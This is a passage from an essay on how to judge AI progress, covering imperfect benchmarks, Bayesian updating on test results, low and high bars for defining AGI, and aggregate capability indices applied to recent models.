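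But a test can be exact without being automatic. Five experts could compare 50 research proposals written by models with 50 written by people, without knowing which were which. A forecaster could predict that the models' proposals will win at least half of the comparisons. The experts' judgements would be subjective, but they could still show that the prediction was wrong. Such a test would cost more and take longer than an automatic one, and the experts might disagree, as Surge AI's raters did when they split five to five over a llama's bell.

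### What imperfect tests can still rule out

A flawed test can still change what a reasonable person believes. Suppose a model that can plan has a 90% chance of passing a planning test, and a model that can't has a 40% chance because of leaked answers and shortcuts. If a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can plan, a pass should raise that to 69% and a fail should lower it to 14%. When a test is fairly easy to pass without the ability it is meant to measure, a pass is weak evidence of the ability, but a fail can be good evidence that the ability is missing.

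Three passes on independent tests of this quality would raise the reader's belief to 92%. Three passes would raise it much less if the tests shared a flaw, such as relying on the same leaked problems. A test with a different weakness is therefore usually more informative than another of the same kind.

Several tests can also put limits around a vague concept. Two forecasters could agree on a low bar that any AGI must clear, such as learning a new office procedure on Monday and applying it without a reminder on Friday, with any notes or tools allowed. They could then agree on a high bar that would certainly be enough to count as AGI, such as outperforming the best human experts at every task. Whatever they mean by AGI, it should arrive between the date when AI first clears the low bar and the date when it first clears the high one.

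If one forecaster expects AI to meet a low bar for AGI in 2027 and a high bar in 2032, while another expects 2040 and 2060, no definition between those bars can reconcile their forecasts, because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. If their ranges are 2027 to 2040 and 2035 to 2050, they might both expect AGI in 2037 under different definitions, and they should compare dates for particular abilities before arguing further.

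Combining many tests gives a similar check on claims about progress. Epoch AI's capabilities index gives GPT-4 a score of 126 (range 121 to 130) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a score of 162 (range 159 to 166). The gap is far larger than the uncertainty, so anyone who says that AI has hardly improved since 2023 has to explain why so many benchmarks are misleading in the same direction. The index can't settle whether Claude Fable 5 is better than GPT-5.5 Pro, because their ranges almost completely overlap.

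The AGI Society's comparison of GPT-6 Astra's results doesn't fully support either side. OpenAI reports that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests knowledge work. The AutomationBench score is hard to reconcile with the claim that it is already AGI. But the model also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels, which people who say that LLMs can't cope with anything unfamiliar have to explain.
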